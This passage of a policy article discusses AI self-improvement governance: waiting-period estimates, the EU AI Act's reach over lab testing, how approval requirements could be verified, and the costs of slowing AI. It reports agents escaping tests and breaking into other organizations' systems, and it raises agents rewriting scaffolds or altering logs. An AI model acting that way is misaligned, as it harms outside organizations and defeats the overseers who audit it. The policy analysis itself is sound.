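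Gould and Bostock (2026) use the same model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* and find that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The effect is limited because researchers keep using the best AI model they already have, which is only slightly weaker than the new one. Amodei has argued that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but on these figures his proposed law would provide only about a third of a year.

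The longer wait could achieve less in practice than estimated. Lifland generously assumes that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement, but Amodei would apply it only to models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company that improved its model a little every week might never trigger it. However, all these estimates come from one model of how AI speeds up research. If progress depends more on large training runs than that model assumes, postponing a run would delay progress more than estimated.

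### Does European law reach inside the laboratory?

The EU AI Act gives the European Commission power over companies that sell general-purpose models in Europe, but it doesn't limit how fast AI may improve itself. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, restrict them or withdraw them from the market, and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

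The Commission may soon use those powers. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on December 4 that it planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as early as that month, after both companies disclosed that agents had escaped from tests and broken into other organizations' systems. *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (The Next Web, 2026) had earlier described the Commission's questions about how the two companies contain and test their models.

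Some lawyers argue that the Act doesn't cover such tests, because it exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market or into service. Testing in real-world conditions isn't exempt, and an attack on a working company network has real consequences. But the Act defines real-world testing as trying out a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation. That definition fits an accidental escape badly, because OpenAI and Anthropic had meant to keep their agents inside a simulation.

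The Commission has a stronger argument if a model was already on the market when the company tested it, because the exemption ends once a model goes on the market. Its argument is weakest for a research model that a company never sells.

This matters for self-improvement because a company could keep its best model private and use it to build the next one. The Act's preamble exempts models used only for internal processes, unless those processes are essential to a product offered to others or affect people's rights. A model that designs the training of a commercial successor is arguably essential to that product. If the Commission or the courts disagree, the Act might not apply to this self-improvement loop until it has produced something for sale.

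### Could anyone check a ban on unapproved self-improvement?

In March 2024, scientists from China and the West met in Beijing for the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of talks on the most serious risks from AI. They proposed that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself, or build new systems of similar or greater ability, without explicit human approval and help.

Whoever enforced an approval requirement would first have to decide what needs approval. Cursor's live training updated a model's weights several times a day, and people had approved the process but not each update. If one approval can cover a whole process, a company could authorize a year of self-improvement at once. But a reviewer who has to approve every change may face thousands a day and approve most of them without understanding them. A workable rule would probably require separate approval for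 large training runs, changes to the system that does the improving, and giving an agent new access.

Large training runs are the easiest to check because they occupy thousands of chips for weeks. Inspectors could compare a company's records with its chip purchases and electricity use. Changes to an agent's scaffold are much harder to detect from outside because the agent can rewrite that code on ordinary computers. Inspectors would need access to the company's internal logs and would have to trust that neither staff nor agents had altered them.

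Checking whether a company had observed a waiting period would be easier, but not simple. An evaluator inside the company could see from the logs whether researchers had used a new model before the period ended. The exemption for safety work complicates this, because a better method for finding errors in a model's reasoning can make the model both safer and more capable. Evaluators must also be free to publish what they find, and METR was only partly free to do so at Anthropic.

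In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of leading AI companies stated that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately slow AI progress across the frontier, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed permanently outlawing superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). OpenAI's leaders have suggested flexible limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence could become. Both ideas would require a reliable way to measure a system's capabilities, preferably before it is fully built.

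### What restraint would cost

One drawback of slowing AI development is that it delays useful inventions. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), the September essay that began his campaign, Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. If AI speeds up medicine as much as he expects, slowing it down will mean that some people die who could have been saved. He still favors a slower pace because he thinks addressing the risks takes time too.

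Critics also worry about losing ground to China. Amodei puts the American lead at no more than six to 12 months in most cases. Much of that lead would disappear if a 60-day wait set American companies back about four months and Chinese companies didn't slow down at all. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that holding back American releases would slow Chinese companies too, because they learn from American models and methods. It estimates that they are six to seven months behind but would be 13 to 14 months behind without that help. ChinaTalk expects restrictions on chips or automated research to shrink the American lead but not eliminate it.

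Some objections concern who would be in charge. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) cites Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, who argues that Amodei says a lot about keeping AI under control but nothing about controlling the officials who could block it. Le Pogam also expects the leading companies, with their many lawyers, to shape the rules and shut out competitors. Sutton opposes central control of AI more generally. Amodei would exempt smaller companies and require a defined procedure for blocking a model, which answers part of the objection. But a small company that grew large enough to compete would face the same rules as its established rivals.

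The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks the greater danger is doing too little. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and says Amodei is offering to slow from 90 kilometers an hour to 85, while he wants to stop the car. The AI Futures Project also favors pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, then trying to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, the project would have American companies resume as slowly as they could without losing the race.

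The commercial cost is uncertain. Anthropic has warned investors in its S-1 that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and reduce its revenue. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the filing as placing recursive self-improvement at the core of the company's business plan. Yet Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced the six-week delay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Investors may have thought the delay would cost little, but index funds also had to buy the stock that day, so the rise is weak evidence of how investors viewed the delay.
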